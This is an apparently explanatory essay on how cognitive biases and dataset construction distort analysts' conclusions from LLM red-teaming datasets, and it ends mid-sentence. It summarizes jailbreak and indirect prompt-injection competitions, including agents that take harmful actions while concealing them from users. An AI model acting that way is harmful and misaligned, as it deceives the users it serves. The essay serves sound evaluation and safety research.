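# Cognitive biases of human analysts reviewing large red-teaming datasets

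## What an attack dataset is and how analysts draw conclusions from it

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. An attack dataset is a stored collection of these attempts, with the model's responses and any labels that people or programs have attached. An analyst, who may not have helped write the attacks, then reads some or all of the dataset and draws conclusions about where the model is weak. Because the dataset is usually too large to read in full, the analyst must choose what to open and when to stop, and cognitive biases can affect those choices. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard, such as the true frequency of an event or the rules of probability.

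The term "red teaming" goes back to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a "red team" played the adversary and a "blue team" defended. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces its spread from there to computer security, airport security and eventually language models. The paper compares ordinary evaluation to running a program's existing tests, and red teaming to finding bugs and writing new tests for them. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) drew on 26 interviews and on observation at three public events, and found four usual steps: organizers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit bad behaviour, and analyse the evidence, which is the step where the analyst works.

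### What one record holds

A record normally has four parts. The attempt is whatever the attacker sent, from a single prompt to a long conversation. The response is what the model produced. The label is someone's verdict on whether the response broke the rules, sometimes with a category or severity score. The metadata includes details such as the model version, the date, who the attacker was and what instructions they were given. The attack success rate is the share of all attempts whose responses were labeled as breaking the rules.

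The meaning of a label varies between datasets. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. In some, the attacker records success afterwards as a yes or no, while others use a numeric score to guide the next attack. Some exercises have one person do every job, while others have some people write the prompts and others judge the results. The paper also supports keeping the instructions with the results. In 22,500 simulated attacks by AI attackers, success rates varied with properties of the instructions, such as their length and whether they included examples.

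Reading the 22,500 attacks in that simulation at one minute each would take 375 hours, or more than nine working weeks, and some datasets are many times larger. So analysts leave most of the dataset unread. They sample, search by keyword, sort by score, or rely on a scanner, which is a program (often a language model) that searches transcripts for a defined behaviour and labels them.

### Four kinds of weakness claim

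A weakness claim is an analyst's statement that a model fails in some describable class of cases. Different weakness claims need different evidence, and an analyst can easily prove one but report another.

- An existence claim holds that a failure can happen at all. One transcript proves it, provided that the response is genuine and really does break the rules. A thousand refusals elsewhere do not count against it.
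- A prevalence claim holds that a failure is common or rare. It needs a count of failures, a count of attempts, and a statement of what those attempts are a sample of.
- A comparative claim holds that one model is weaker than another. It needs the same attempts against both models, or attempts drawn in the same way, with one rule for judging them.
- A causal claim gives the reason for the failure. It needs a test in which the supposed cause varies and everything else stays fixed.

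An analyst who reads a sample carefully and finds no failures can still misjudge how common failures are in the dataset. If the true share of failures is *p*, the chance that a random sample of *n* transcripts contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Finding no failures in 300 transcripts is therefore compatible with a failure share of about 1%, or about 400 failures in a dataset of 40,000 attempts.

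Comparative claims are difficult because exercises differ so much. Feffer and colleagues point out that two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same harm may share almost no properties in their instructions. A gap between two stored success rates may therefore have little to do with the models. Causal claims require controlled comparisons like those in their simulations, which changed only the instructions and kept the attacking model, the procedure for refining attacks and the judge constant. An attack dataset that many people have built up over time may contain no such matched cases, so the analyst may have to go back to the model and run the test.

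### Two accounts of how analysts work

Most research on this kind of reading comes from intelligence analysis, where the standard model is Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card's sensemaking loop. Sensemaking means repeatedly gathering, sorting and explaining information until an account of it emerges. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes two linked loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst searches for, filters and reads information, and extracts what seems useful. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst builds and revises a mental model that best fits the evidence. In the 2005 version of the model's diagram, material moves from outside sources into a "shoebox" of possibly relevant items, then into an evidence file, a schema (an organized arrangement of the evidence), a hypothesis and finally a presentation. Analysts also move backwards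 through these stages, for example when they need more data to assess a hypothesis.

The report behind this account includes ten interviews with intelligence analysts, who described difficult assignments from their own careers. Pirolli calls the diagram notional, and the interview study warns against generalizing from one type of intelligence task to others. The stages describe work on an attack dataset well enough. However, intelligence analysts must constantly ask whether a source is lying, whereas a stored transcript is normally a faithful record of what the attacker and the model wrote. Analysts of an attack dataset mainly have to question the labels and how the transcripts were collected.

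Berret and Munzner (2022), in *Iceberg Sensemaking*, object that models like this one introduce schemas too late. They argue that people have unstated schemas before they see any data, and that every dataset already has somebody's schema built into it. They also object that the established models describe successful sensemaking and mostly leave out how it fails. They support their own model with conceptual argument and four worked scenarios, not experiments, but their point about built-in schemas applies directly to attack datasets, where the harm categories are defined before the analyst sees the data.

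In the data/frame account, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed, a frame is a story, map or explanation that accounts for the data. Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, define sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. One or two early pieces of data act as anchors that bring a frame to mind, and the frame then guides what the person looks for and considers relevant. People may then elaborate the frame, question it, preserve it (often by explaining away data that don't fit), compare it with others, seek a new one, or reframe.

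The research behind the model resembles transcript reading more closely than most research does. Twelve US Army specialists in information operations, six experts and six novices, read strings of 11 to 17 short situation reports from peacekeeping in Bosnia, one at a time, and commented as they went. The researchers had mixed in messages that were pure noise. All twelve specialists looked for connections between messages, including the noise. Novices more often dismissed important signals, and experts more often questioned the quality of the data. Linking those reports made sense because they told unfolding stories. But attacks by different people may have no connection, so an analyst who links them into a story may be inventing it.

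Both accounts assume a human reader at every stage, which is no longer a safe assumption. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty, 2026) tested GPT-4, now an old model, on ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. GPT-4 tended to merge the stages, forming hypotheses while it was still extracting facts. Without constraints on its approach, it covered 10 of the 15 hypotheses in the answer key, compared with 4 for crowd workers, but only 6 of the relevant facts, compared with their 17. The test was preliminary, and newer models may do much better. Still, an analyst who delegates the reading to a model may get a plausible hypothesis first and then have to look for evidence.

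### Salience, anchoring and confirmation bias

Calling a judgement biased requires saying what the right judgement would have been. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that most named biases describe gaps between human and rational decisions but do not explain how people decide.

Salience is how strongly an item draws attention, regardless of its weight as evidence. It becomes a source of error when analysts judge how common a failure is by how easily they notice or recall examples of it. The correct measure is the failure's frequency in the dataset, which analysts can get from a full count or estimate from a random sample.

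Anchoring is the pull of a first number, example or label on later judgements. The same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in whatever order it arrives. The first item deserves some weight if it is informative, but giving it extra weight because it came first is an error.

Confirmation bias means seeking, noticing or weighting evidence in favour of a belief one already holds. The standard comes from probability theory. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

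odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

Evidence is diagnostic when it is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. If it is equally probable under both, so that the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, it should not change an analyst's belief, however much of it there is.

### One claim, from search to presentation

A hypothetical example shows where each bias can affect the analysis. A dataset contains 40,000 attempts to attack one chatbot, of which 2,000, or 5%, are labeled as successes. The analyst opens a list sorted with the most severe cases first. In the first case, an attacker asked the chatbot to translate a French text and got back instructions for making a poison.

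The analyst searches for "translate" because the alarming transcript is salient. The exercise was meant to find successes, so the analyst then filters for them and finds 60. Confirmation bias can enter here even if the analyst does not feel partial. The filter would return successes whether or not translation helps the attacker, so the 60 transcripts provide almost no evidence about whether it does.

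While extracting passages, the analyst meets cases that combine translation with role-play or flattery, and files them under translation because that was the first example. This is anchoring, and a scanner's label reading "translation attack" would have the same effect. The category may also drift as the analyst arranges the evidence. For example, it may be unclear whether an attempt written in French counts if nobody asked for a translation. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) added a "Not Sure" label to their auditing tool partly because people's idea of what they are labelling changes as they go.

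By now the analyst hypothesizes that treating a request as a translation task makes the model less likely to refuse it. The analyst finds some translation attempts that the model refused and attributes the refusals to clumsy attackers, which in data/frame terms preserves the frame. The presentation opens with the poison transcript, so its readers start from the same anchor as the analyst.

It would have helped to count all the translation attempts, including the failures. Suppose the dataset contains 1,500 of them. The 60 successes would then be a success rate of 4%, compared with about 5% for the other attempts (1,940 of 38,500). These counts still show that translation can work, but they don't support the idea that it works unusually well. They don't refute it either, because the people who used translation may have asked for more dangerous things. To settle the matter, the analyst would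 have to send the model the same requests with and without the translation wrapper.

### The case for shortcuts

Klein and others who study experts at work doubt that such habits are faults to train away. Experts use a frame adopted early to decide what to look at next, and a person without one cannot tell signal from noise. According to a reader's summary in the discussion of Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, Klein and his co-authors hold that people who tried to keep an open mind, or delayed forming a view, did worse than experts in nearly all the natural settings they examined. They present this as a prediction that a single expert counterexample could refute. The National Academies also acknowledge that many biases are useful because they reduce mental load and allow fast decisions.

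The Army research supports only part of this. In a later experiment by Sieck and colleagues, participants read about Serb students in Kosovo who had stopped riding a bus after the US military withdrew its escorts. Half of the experts asked why the students had stopped, compared with 10% of laypeople and 4% of trained novices. But field experience did not make people more likely to find the right explanation, which was that the students' mothers had forbidden it. Only three participants in the whole study came close. Across the experiments, confidence rose with experience, and the researchers called the evidence that experts fixate less "quite mixed".

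An analyst's shortcuts are probably more trustworthy when the analyst gets feedback on earlier judgments. Fire commanders get this feedback quickly, because they soon see whether a fire behaved as they expected. But an analyst who reports a weakness in a model may never learn whether it was real, particularly if the developers retrain the model before anybody checks. Without feedback, an analyst could grow more confident over years of reading transcripts without becoming more accurate.

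### What has been studied directly

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published controlled experiment on analysts reading a stored red-teaming dataset. The closest work is an auditing study by Rastogi and colleagues, who watched six specialists in algorithmic harm think aloud as they looked for failures in a sentiment classifier, then had industry practitioners audit a sentiment classifier and GPT-3. The practitioners found failures on 26 topics, and the researchers noted confirmation bias at the stage of forming hypotheses. But the participants probed live models, so they could test a hunch immediately, and they didn't have to work through a backlog of other people's attacks. The study also had no control group for measuring the size of the bias.

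Other studies whose titles sound relevant are about attackers. Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, examined cognitive bias in human red-teamers on a cyber range, a practice network for simulated intrusions. The red-teamers carried out attacks rather than reviewing a dataset of them.

The rest of the evidence therefore comes from other fields. Research on intelligence analysis provides the models of how analysts work and most trials of remedies for bias, usually with small files of evidence and a known answer. Visual analytics, the analysis of data through interactive displays, provides experiments on what people notice on a screen. Research on annotation shows how suggested labels affect people who judge items one at a time, and research on model debugging shows how people explain a model's errors. Laboratory psychology provides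 cleaner measurements on more artificial tasks. For example, *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture* reports a computer model that correctly predicted the presence and size of confirmation bias and anchoring in two groups of people estimating probabilities in spatial problems. Findings like these make it likely that the same biases affect readers of attack datasets, but they don't show how large the effects are there, and nobody seems to have measured them.

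## Distortions already in the data before anyone reads it

An analyst with no cognitive biases could still draw false conclusions from an attack dataset. Attackers choose what to try, their pay affects how they spend their time, and which attempts count depends on how someone defined success. Careful reading may not reveal the resulting gaps, because the transcripts that would fill them don't exist.

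*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) presents 38,961 attacks that crowdworkers made on chatbots from the AI company Anthropic between November 2021 and June 2022. The chatbots are long obsolete, but the paper describes in unusual detail how the dataset came about.

### Who wrote the attacks, and for what pay

The 324 workers all lived in the United States, and most came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker held a conversation with a chatbot, tried to make it say something harmful, and then rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The workers chose their own topics and were given a short list of examples to start from.

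About 50 of the 324 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, an average of roughly 620 each, compared with 28 each for the other 274. A pattern in the dataset may therefore come from the habits of a few dozen people. If a prolific worker favours one topic, that topic will look important, and if the same worker is too quick to rate attacks as successful, the model will look weak on that topic.

Attacks by one person also tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent attacks. Under a standard correction from survey statistics, *m* attacks from one worker are worth about *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent attacks, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. If ρ were 0.05, a modest value chosen for illustration, 620 attacks would be worth about 19 independent ones. The correction matters to an analyst who wants to know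 what other attackers would find, and not only what this dataset contains.

Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so faster workers earned more per hour. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers reused an attack template, changing only a word or two each time. Software that deletes exact duplicates would leave these attacks in place, and an analyst who counted them separately would give their topic too much weight.

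The researchers' needs also affected the dataset. They tested twelve models (four types in three sizes), but 46% of the attacks (17,739) target one model because the researchers were using those conversations to train a scoring system. An average over the whole dataset is therefore weighted heavily toward that model. The interface also showed workers two responses at every turn and asked them to pick the more harmful one. If each response independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the two is harmful. A failure rate calculated from these transcripts therefore overstates how often a user who sees a single response would encounter a failure.

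The researchers assigned workers to models at random, which helps protect comparisons between models from these distortions. Their main comparisons held when they reanalysed the data to allow for differences in workers' skill, harmful intent and recruitment platform. Random assignment does not protect claims about which topics are dangerous, because the workers chose the topics.

### Missing topics and missing labels

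Only 1,000 of the attacks, about 3%, have topic tags, and they all come from two of the twelve models. Reviewers could give each attack up to two of 20 tags. The researchers drew up the list of tags from published taxonomies, industry moderation guidelines and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations. Using those conversations skews the list towards extreme cases, which readers already tend to give too much weight to. Reviewers often chose "Other", and the researchers concluded that no fixed list was likely to cover everything.

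Tags such as self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were among the less common. The instructions encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material, so the number of attacks on a topic reflects how many people were willing to try it more than how the models behaved. To judge a model, an analyst needs the success rate of those attacks, and an unpopular topic may have too few attacks to estimate it.

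Some kinds of attack are missing from the data. Anthropic's staff had found in informal testing that role-play attacks worked on one type of model, but the published dataset contains none. It also contains no attacks involving computer code, although the models were trained partly on code. An analyst who searched for either kind would find no successes and might conclude that the models had resisted these attacks, when no one contributing to the dataset had tried them.

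Before releasing the dataset, the researchers also deleted every transcript in which a pattern-matching filter found what looked like personal information, such as an address. They had earlier found a cluster of 916 attacks that sought such information. The filter probably removed successful attacks of this kind more often than failed ones, because a refusal contains no address to detect. Privacy failures may therefore look rarer in the public dataset than they were. However, the models had made up some of the addresses, so not every apparent leak was real.

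### How far people agree that an attack succeeded

The attackers' ratings are also less solid than they look. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of the 1,000 sampled attacks on the same scale that the attackers had used. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

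Observed agreement is the share of pairs of ratings that match. Chance agreement is the share that would match if the raters gave out the same mix of ratings at random. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

Kappa was 0.32 for the attacker and the three reviewers together. When the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, counting a 3 or 4 as a success, it rose to 0.49. Leaving out the attacker's rating raised it to 0.55. The researchers called this "poor to fair agreement".

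Attackers rated about 35% of all attacks as successful. If every rater said yes that often, two raters would agree by chance on 54.5% of attacks (0.35² + 0.65²), and a kappa of 0.49 would mean that they actually agree on about 77%. Much of that agreement is about failures. If one rater calls an attack a success, the chance that another agrees is *p* + κ(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of attacks that raters call successful. That chance is 67% here, but it would be 52% at the same kappa if raters called only 5% of attacks successful. In a dataset where successes are rare, a second reader might therefore reject almost half of the labeled successes.

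The disagreement likely has several causes. The researchers deliberately let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. Some attacks also asked for things that a layperson cannot check, such as instructions for making a drug, and the researchers did not know whether the workers had the expertise to judge the answers. If workers count a convincing but wrong answer as a success, the model will look more dangerous in chemistry than it is. Random disagreement mostly makes real patterns harder to see, but errors that are more common in one topic than in another can create a pattern that isn't there.

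### Two measures of success and two answers about model size

Ganguli and colleagues also scored every conversation automatically. They trained a model on the workers' choices between pairs of responses, so that it gave lower scores to more harmful responses, and recorded the lowest score in each conversation. This gave them a second way to test whether larger models are harder to attack.

The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size. By the harm score, one type of model became harder to attack as it grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. This type was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. The other three types showed no trend on either measure. The paper's abstract reports the harm score result.

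Neither measure is conclusive. The researchers had trained the RLHF models to do well on the same harm score, so good scores partly reflected that training, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. The attackers' ratings don't have this problem, but they depend on hundreds of personal standards, which could hide a real trend. The two measures were correlated, but attacks with the same rating varied widely in their harm scores.

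Other findings held on both measures, so they deserve more confidence. Prompting a model with examples of good behaviour made little difference, while generating 16 responses and showing workers only the two least harmful made attacks much harder. An analyst with only one measure could not have told which findings held on both.

### Prizes and automated judges

Later exercises have replaced piecework with prizes and self-ratings with automated judges. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report on a month-long competition that collected 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or databases. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, and more than 60,000 attacks succeeded.

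The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed, and being the first to break a model. Participants therefore had good reason to reuse attacks that worked and little reason to explore a failure that might earn nothing. One model entered late, after attackers had practised on the others, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the attack success rate against it.

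Automated judges first decided whether each attack had succeeded. Depending on the scenario, they used a program that checked whether the agent had taken a particular action, a vote by three language models, or both. Participants whose attacks were judged to have failed could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK AI Security Institute. There was no similar process for attacks wrongly judged successful, and the participants who benefited from those errors had no reason to complain. Appeals could therefore only add to the count of successes.

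The organizers found false successes when they read some of the transcripts. In one scenario, an attack succeeded if the agent wrote in French against its instructions, and the judges accepted a response that repeated a single word many times. The organizers applied a stricter judge when they selected 4,700 successful attacks for a benchmark. But the benchmark contains only attacks that worked, so an analyst cannot use it to find out how often attacks fail.

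*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller competition with 464 participants, 13 models, 41 scenarios and a $40,000 prize pool. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions reach the agent through material it handles for a user, such as an email or a web page. As in the 2022 dataset, a few people did most of the work, with the top 50 participants accounting for about 88% of the activity.

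The researchers looked for families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. They found five, and four of them each came from a single person. The largest had 63 attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. This is good evidence that those models shared a weakness, but the family's size reflects one person's persistence and doesn't measure how often attackers in general would find the weakness.

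In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the action check about 16% of the time, but only about half of those also passed the reply check. An analyst who assumed the model had resisted in every recorded failure would miss the cases in which it took the harmful action but showed signs of it in its reply.

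Participants also chose which attempts to send for judging. They held 271,588 conversations with the agents and submitted 67,634. The other 203,954, or 75%, have no verdict, and the published success rates count them as failed attempts. Most probably were, since participants had seen the agent's response before deciding whether to submit. But a participant trying to win a prize might easily have passed over a different kind of misbehavior by the agent that the scenario did not reward.

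The organizers made comparisons between the models more credible by hiding the models' names and varying the order in which participants saw them. Most models were each attacked by between 130 and 160 people, and the models with more attackers did not have clearly higher attack success rates. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the differences between models are real, but warn against treating the rates as measures of security in actual use. Both conclusions seem right. The gap between 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is hard to explain by uneven effort alone, and either number would change under a different definition of success.

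A recorded success may not be repeatable. When the researchers reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, many failed against the same model they had beaten before. The selection was also uneven, with 344 attacks that had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 against Claude Opus 4.5, so someone studying it to learn how to attack AI agents would mostly learn what works against the weaker ones.

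### When two success rates can be compared

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the competition from the last quarter of 2025 to August 2026. Comparing the results of such exercises can easily lead to wrong conclusions about whether agents are getting safer, because each of the two published competitions has more than one possible success rate.

| Competition | What the successes are divided by | Success rate |
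|---|---|---|
| 2025 | All attempts | 3.4% |
| 2025 | User sessions | 12.7% |
| 2026 | All conversations | 3.2% |
| 2026 | Conversations submitted for judging | 12.8% |

An analyst who compared the success rate per session in 2025 with the rate per conversation in 2026 would report a fall of three quarters. Comparing the rate per attempt in 2025 with the rate per submission in 2026 would show an almost fourfold rise, and the other two pairings would show hardly any change. None of these comparisons is valid, even those with similar denominators, because the models, scenarios and success criteria all differed.

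In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what the attackers want, what they are allowed to do, and what counts as success. They consider two rates comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately measures its own probability (measurement validity).

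A difference in the number of tries is a common reason for failing the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another on the same model. The first method had 392 responses to choose from for each harmful request, and the second had one. Suppose a model produces a harmful response to a request 1% of the time. With one try per request, the expected success rate is 1%. With 392 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%, even though the model is equally weak in both cases.

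To test the effect of repetition alone, they also sent plain, unmodified requests to an old Llama 2 model. With 50 tries each, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Another study had reported 88% for the best specialized method against that model. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the success attributed to clever methods comes from the number of tries.

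Judges can cause a failure of the second condition. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = (true successes caught × α) + (false alarms × (1 − α))

Here "true successes caught" is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and "false alarms" is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In the paper's example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of successes with 16% false alarms on the first system, and 90% with 30% false alarms on the second. With 1,000 attacks on each system, the judge would count 460 successes on the first (380 real and 80 false) and 600 on the second (450 real and 150 false). An analyst would see a 14-percentage-point gap between two equally safe systems.

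Prompts can also be wrongly labeled as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts on political activities in a published set of "harmful" prompts. Attacks in this category had shown very high success rates. The researchers found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and would not break it in two. The dataset therefore counts some appropriate answers as weaknesses in the model.

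Analysts often cannot correct such problems afterwards because the stored records lack the necessary detail. If a dataset keeps only the best of many responses, for example, analysts cannot recover the success rate for a single try. These problems affect comparisons and measurements, but not claims that a behavior occurred at least once.

### What the attackers believed

Attackers' own cognitive biases affect which attempts end up in the dataset. Suppose attackers hear that a model is weak against translation requests. They make 500 attempts of that kind and 50 of another, and 4% of each succeed. The dataset then contains 20 successes with translation and two with the other approach. An analyst who counts only successes will take this as confirmation of the rumour, although the model is equally weak against both.

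The best evidence that professional attackers have such biases comes from computer security. Gutzwiller, Rheem and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Analysis of Decision-Making Biases of Professional Red Teamers*, reanalysed an experiment in which professionals spent two days attacking a simulated company network. The 138 participants had to report anything useful to a fictitious teammate, and the researchers coded more than 4,000 of these messages. They recorded confirmation bias when a participant expressed a belief about a machine, reported evidence against it, and then expressed the same belief again.

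The 72 cases found came from 28 participants, and a few people on the second day accounted for more than half of them, so the bias was present but far from universal. The method may overcount it, since trying again after one failed attempt is often sensible. It could also miss cases, because it relied on what people chose to write down.

The experiment also tested framing, the effect of presenting the same situation differently. Its organizers had told some participants that the network might contain decoys, and Gutzwiller and colleagues found that this warning appeared to make attackers interact with fewer systems. They call their evidence exploratory, and attacking a network differs from attacking a language model. Still, the finding fits with the simulations by Feffer and colleagues, in which success rates varied with the instructions to AI attackers. If a briefing makes attackers cautious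 about some targets, the dataset will contain fewer attempts on them, and an analyst who hasn't seen the briefing may think those targets are secure.

The GAMBiT experiments, in which red-teamers attacked a practice network, set out to provoke such biases. *Guarding against malicious biased threats (GAMBiT) datasets* describes built-in triggers for five of them, including confirmation bias and the tendency to persist because of effort already spent. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gives the example of attackers who regard failed attempts as "almost working" in a data sheet for one of the experiments. Such thinking could affect the labels as well as the choice of attacks. Where attackers rate their own success, as they did in 2022, they might give a 2 or 3 to an attempt that an uninvolved person would rate 0.

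## Salience: vivid attacks are noticed and rare ones are missed

Even a representative, correctly labeled attack dataset can mislead analysts, because some transcripts are easier to notice and remember than others. They may think striking failures are more common than they are, and they may overlook failures that are rare or look dull. Psychologists have studied the first error mainly with memory experiments and the second with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target in an image. These experiments did not use attack transcripts.

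### Why striking cases seem common

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this shortcut the availability heuristic. In the experiment most like reading a dataset, participants heard a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. One group wrote down the names they could remember, averaging 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 people judged whether their list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

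In a better-known experiment, participants judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 participants chose first place for most of the letters. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that words beginning with K come to mind more easily than words with K in third place.

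Later critics objected to the choice of letters. Only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and all five letters in the experiment were among them. Someone who correctly believed that most consonants are more common in first place, and applied that rule to every letter, would have been wrong about all five without relying on ease of recall. The names experiment avoids this problem but leaves the mechanism unclear. Participants may have judged by how easily they recalled the famous names, or by how many names of each sex they remembered. Either habit would mislead an analyst who judges proportions from memory.

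Tversky and Kahneman noted, however, that people judge relative frequencies quite accurately in long series of simple events, such as 1,000 flashes of coloured lights. An analyst who has labeled thousands of similar transcripts may therefore have a fair sense of how frequent the common types are. The risk of misjudging frequency is greater if the analyst has read for only a short time and a few transcripts were much more memorable than the rest.

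Availability may also distort judgements about how often two things occur together. Tversky and Kahneman used it to explain earlier experiments in which untrained people looked at drawings alongside diagnoses of the patients who had supposedly made them. The participants greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients drew peculiar eyes, and such errors persisted even when the true correlation was negative. Similarly, an analyst might remember role-play attacks as usually asking about weapons because the two seem to belong together. A table counting attacks by technique and topic would show how often they actually coincide.

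### How a severity ranking changes the proportions

Suppose a dataset contains 3,000 successful attacks, and 300 of them (10%) are of one shocking type. An analyst reads the 100 transcripts ranked most severe and finds that 60% are of this type, six times the true share.

The ranking selected 20% of the shocking transcripts (60 of 300) and about 1.5% of the others (40 of 2,700), so a shocking transcript was 13.5 times as likely to appear on the list. An analyst who knew both rates could correct for this by dividing each count by its rate, which recovers the original totals of 300 and 2,700. But finding the rates requires counting each type in the whole dataset or estimating those counts from a random sample.

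Memory would probably distort the proportions much less than the ranking does. In the names experiment, people recalled about 65% of the famous names and 42% of the others. If analysts remembered shocking and ordinary transcripts at those rates, an analyst who read 100 random transcripts, 10 of them shocking, would remember about 6 shocking ones and 38 others. Shocking transcripts would make up 15% of those remembered, compared with 70% for an analyst who had read the severity list. The recall rates come from a very different task, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that analysts should worry first about how they choose what to read.

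### Why people miss rare targets

When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

The best evidence about professionals comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into the routine work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, keeping cancer rare, at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15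 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to a reader who expected them.

The laboratory readers also knew they were in a study, so prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge is unlikely to explain the result, because radiologists should be more motivated when they think a real patient's health is at stake.

Searchers can miss rare types of target even when targets in general are fairly common. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of a mobile game about airport security. The game had 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared in less than 0.15% of searches. An attack dataset may similarly contain many successes overall but only a few examples of some types.

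In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. Some worked through long blocks of images, knowing that 10% of the cells were cancerous.

| Searchers and task | How common the target was | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists reading mammograms | 50% | 12% |
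| Radiologists reading mammograms | about 1% | 30% |
| Students sorting blood cells | 10% | 51% |
| Game players, by type of item | above 1% | 8% |
| Game players, by type of item | below 0.15% | 73% |

The tasks varied in difficulty, so only rows for the same task can be compared. The figures for the game come from a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

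The effect does not appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy.

### Seeing less or demanding more evidence

A searcher may miss a target through failing to tell it apart from harmless items, or through demanding too much evidence before reporting it. Signal detection theory separates these using the hit rate (the share of targets reported) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless items reported as targets):

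sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Higher sensitivity means better discrimination, and a higher criterion means more reluctance to report a target.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion was higher by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not clearly change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

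The radiologists' results fit this pattern only in part. Their false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. The criterion calculated from their hit and false alarm rates was higher in the clinic than in the laboratory (0.16 versus −0.28), and sensitivity was lower (1.37 versus 1.79). The radiologists may therefore also have been somewhat worse at telling the cases apart in the clinic, but the comparison can't establish that because the two settings had different readers.

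Raising the criterion for rare targets is often rational. If *p* is the share of items that are targets, a searcher who wants to minimize the total cost of errors should report a target only when:

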